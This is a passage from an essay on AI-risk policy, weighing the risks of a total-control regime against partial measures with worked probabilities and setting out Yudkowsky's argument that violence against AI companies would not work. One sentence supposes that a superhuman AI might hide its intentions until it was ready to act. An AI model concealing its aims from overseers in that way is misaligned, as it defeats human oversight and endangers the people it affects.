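What uncertainty can do is make waiting worthwhile. If governments could find out whether the threat was real before imposing total control, they would need the regime only one time in ten. With an 8% danger of tyranny whenever they used it, the total risk would be

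0.1 × (20% + 8%) = 2.8%,

plus whatever risk they ran while waiting. That is better than choosing now, as long as waiting adds less than about 5 points. But it works only if clear evidence arrives before the catastrophe, and if governments can then act quickly. Yudkowsky doubts that it would, because a lab could cross a critical line without noticing and a superhuman AI might hide its intentions until it was ready to act.

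Governments can prepare now to respond faster later. Astral Codex Ten defends Plan A partly on these grounds. Nobody expects governments to adopt the plan today, so its supporters want to take "low-risk, reversible steps" that make decisive action possible later. Scher and colleagues also propose starting in stages. A chip registry or better monitoring devices might not reduce the risk much by themselves, but total control would take years to set up without them. Someone who puts the risk at 10% today and would support total control at 20% should therefore want to start preparing now.

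These preparations could themselves gradually be put to other uses, so it matters a lot how easily a government can undo them. Closing a registry is easier than removing an off-switch from millions of chips.

Yudkowsky also denies that a ban would require a world tyranny. Countries slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades without a global dictatorship, though some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a dictatorship could stop every country from getting them. Most people never had to obey the IAEA in their daily lives, and he says a ban on smuggling chips to build a superintelligence would hardly affect most people either. Astral Codex Ten tells a story about a Washington insider who kept hearing from technology people that some rule would need a world dictatorship, even though governments had regulated something like eggs or milk that way for fifty years.

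The nuclear comparison is reassuring about a regime that covers only large data centres, but less so about Yudkowsky's, because his limit on computing power would fall over time and could eventually apply to home computers.

### What people believe and what they can pass

Some people do hold inconsistent views. It is contradictory, for example, to say that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, that audits would barely reduce that risk, that stricter controls would work and wouldn't be dangerous, and that audits are still the best policy. But someone who calls audits the best policy that Congress might pass is making a forecast about politics, and could still support total control if it ever came to a vote.

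Yudkowsky himself thought a six-month pause was far too little but still better than none. He also added a note to his TIME article saying he didn't expect anyone to adopt his proposal. Lifland's first choice would be to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach a deal with China. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing.

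A campaigner can even believe that total control is the best policy and rationally work for something else. Suppose the risk is 10% with no new policy, 8% with partial measures and 5% with total control, including the danger of tyranny. If a campaign for partial measures has a 50% chance of success, the expected risk is

0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 10% = 9%.

If a campaign for total control has a 5% chance, the expected risk is

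0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.75%.

The campaign for total control would need a 20% chance of success to do as well. This assumes that a campaigner has to choose, and that passing a weak law doesn't affect the chances of a strong one. But a weak law could build the agencies that a strong one needs, or persuade voters that the government had dealt with the problem.

Because of that second possibility, campaigners should be honest about what a compromise would achieve. Part of Yudkowsky's complaint in 2023 was that people first hearing about the danger deserved to know how bad it was, and shouldn't be told that a six-month pause would fix it. Someone who believes the threat is extreme can consistently support a weak measure, but usually can't consistently call it sufficient.

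### Why believers don't have to turn to violence

Some critics extend the consistency argument, saying that people who expect extinction ought to favour violence against AI companies. Yudkowsky answered these critics in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. He has moral objections to such attacks, but his main argument is that violence wouldn't work, which he thinks should convince even people who don't share those objections.

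No single person or company is essential to AI. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it would have used. A researcher's disappearance would delay some discovery by a few months at most. To prevent superintelligence, a ban has to apply to everyone everywhere, and only states acting together can enforce one. Violent attacks also frighten the public and politicians, whose support a treaty would need. Yudkowsky compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't help however certain the diagnosis was.

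He also accepts that a treaty, like any law, would rest on force, but he distinguishes lawful force from violence in the ordinary sense. His reason is that people can learn what a law forbids and avoid punishment by obeying it, whereas nobody can predict what an angry stranger will do.

One of his readers objected that states can also be arbitrary and unpredictable, so state force isn't always avoidable. Others debated his claim that nonviolent movements succeed more often. One who had reviewed the research was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't. Another replied that researchers may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works, and that successful violent movements tend to rewrite their history.

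The critics' inference fails despite these objections, because Yudkowsky's argument depends only on the narrower claim that attacks on individuals can't stop a worldwide industry, which is hard to dispute. The argument is a less complete answer to someone who values even a short delay, but that person would still have to expect the attack to gain more time than the backlash would lose. The moral case against attacking people doesn't depend on this calculation.
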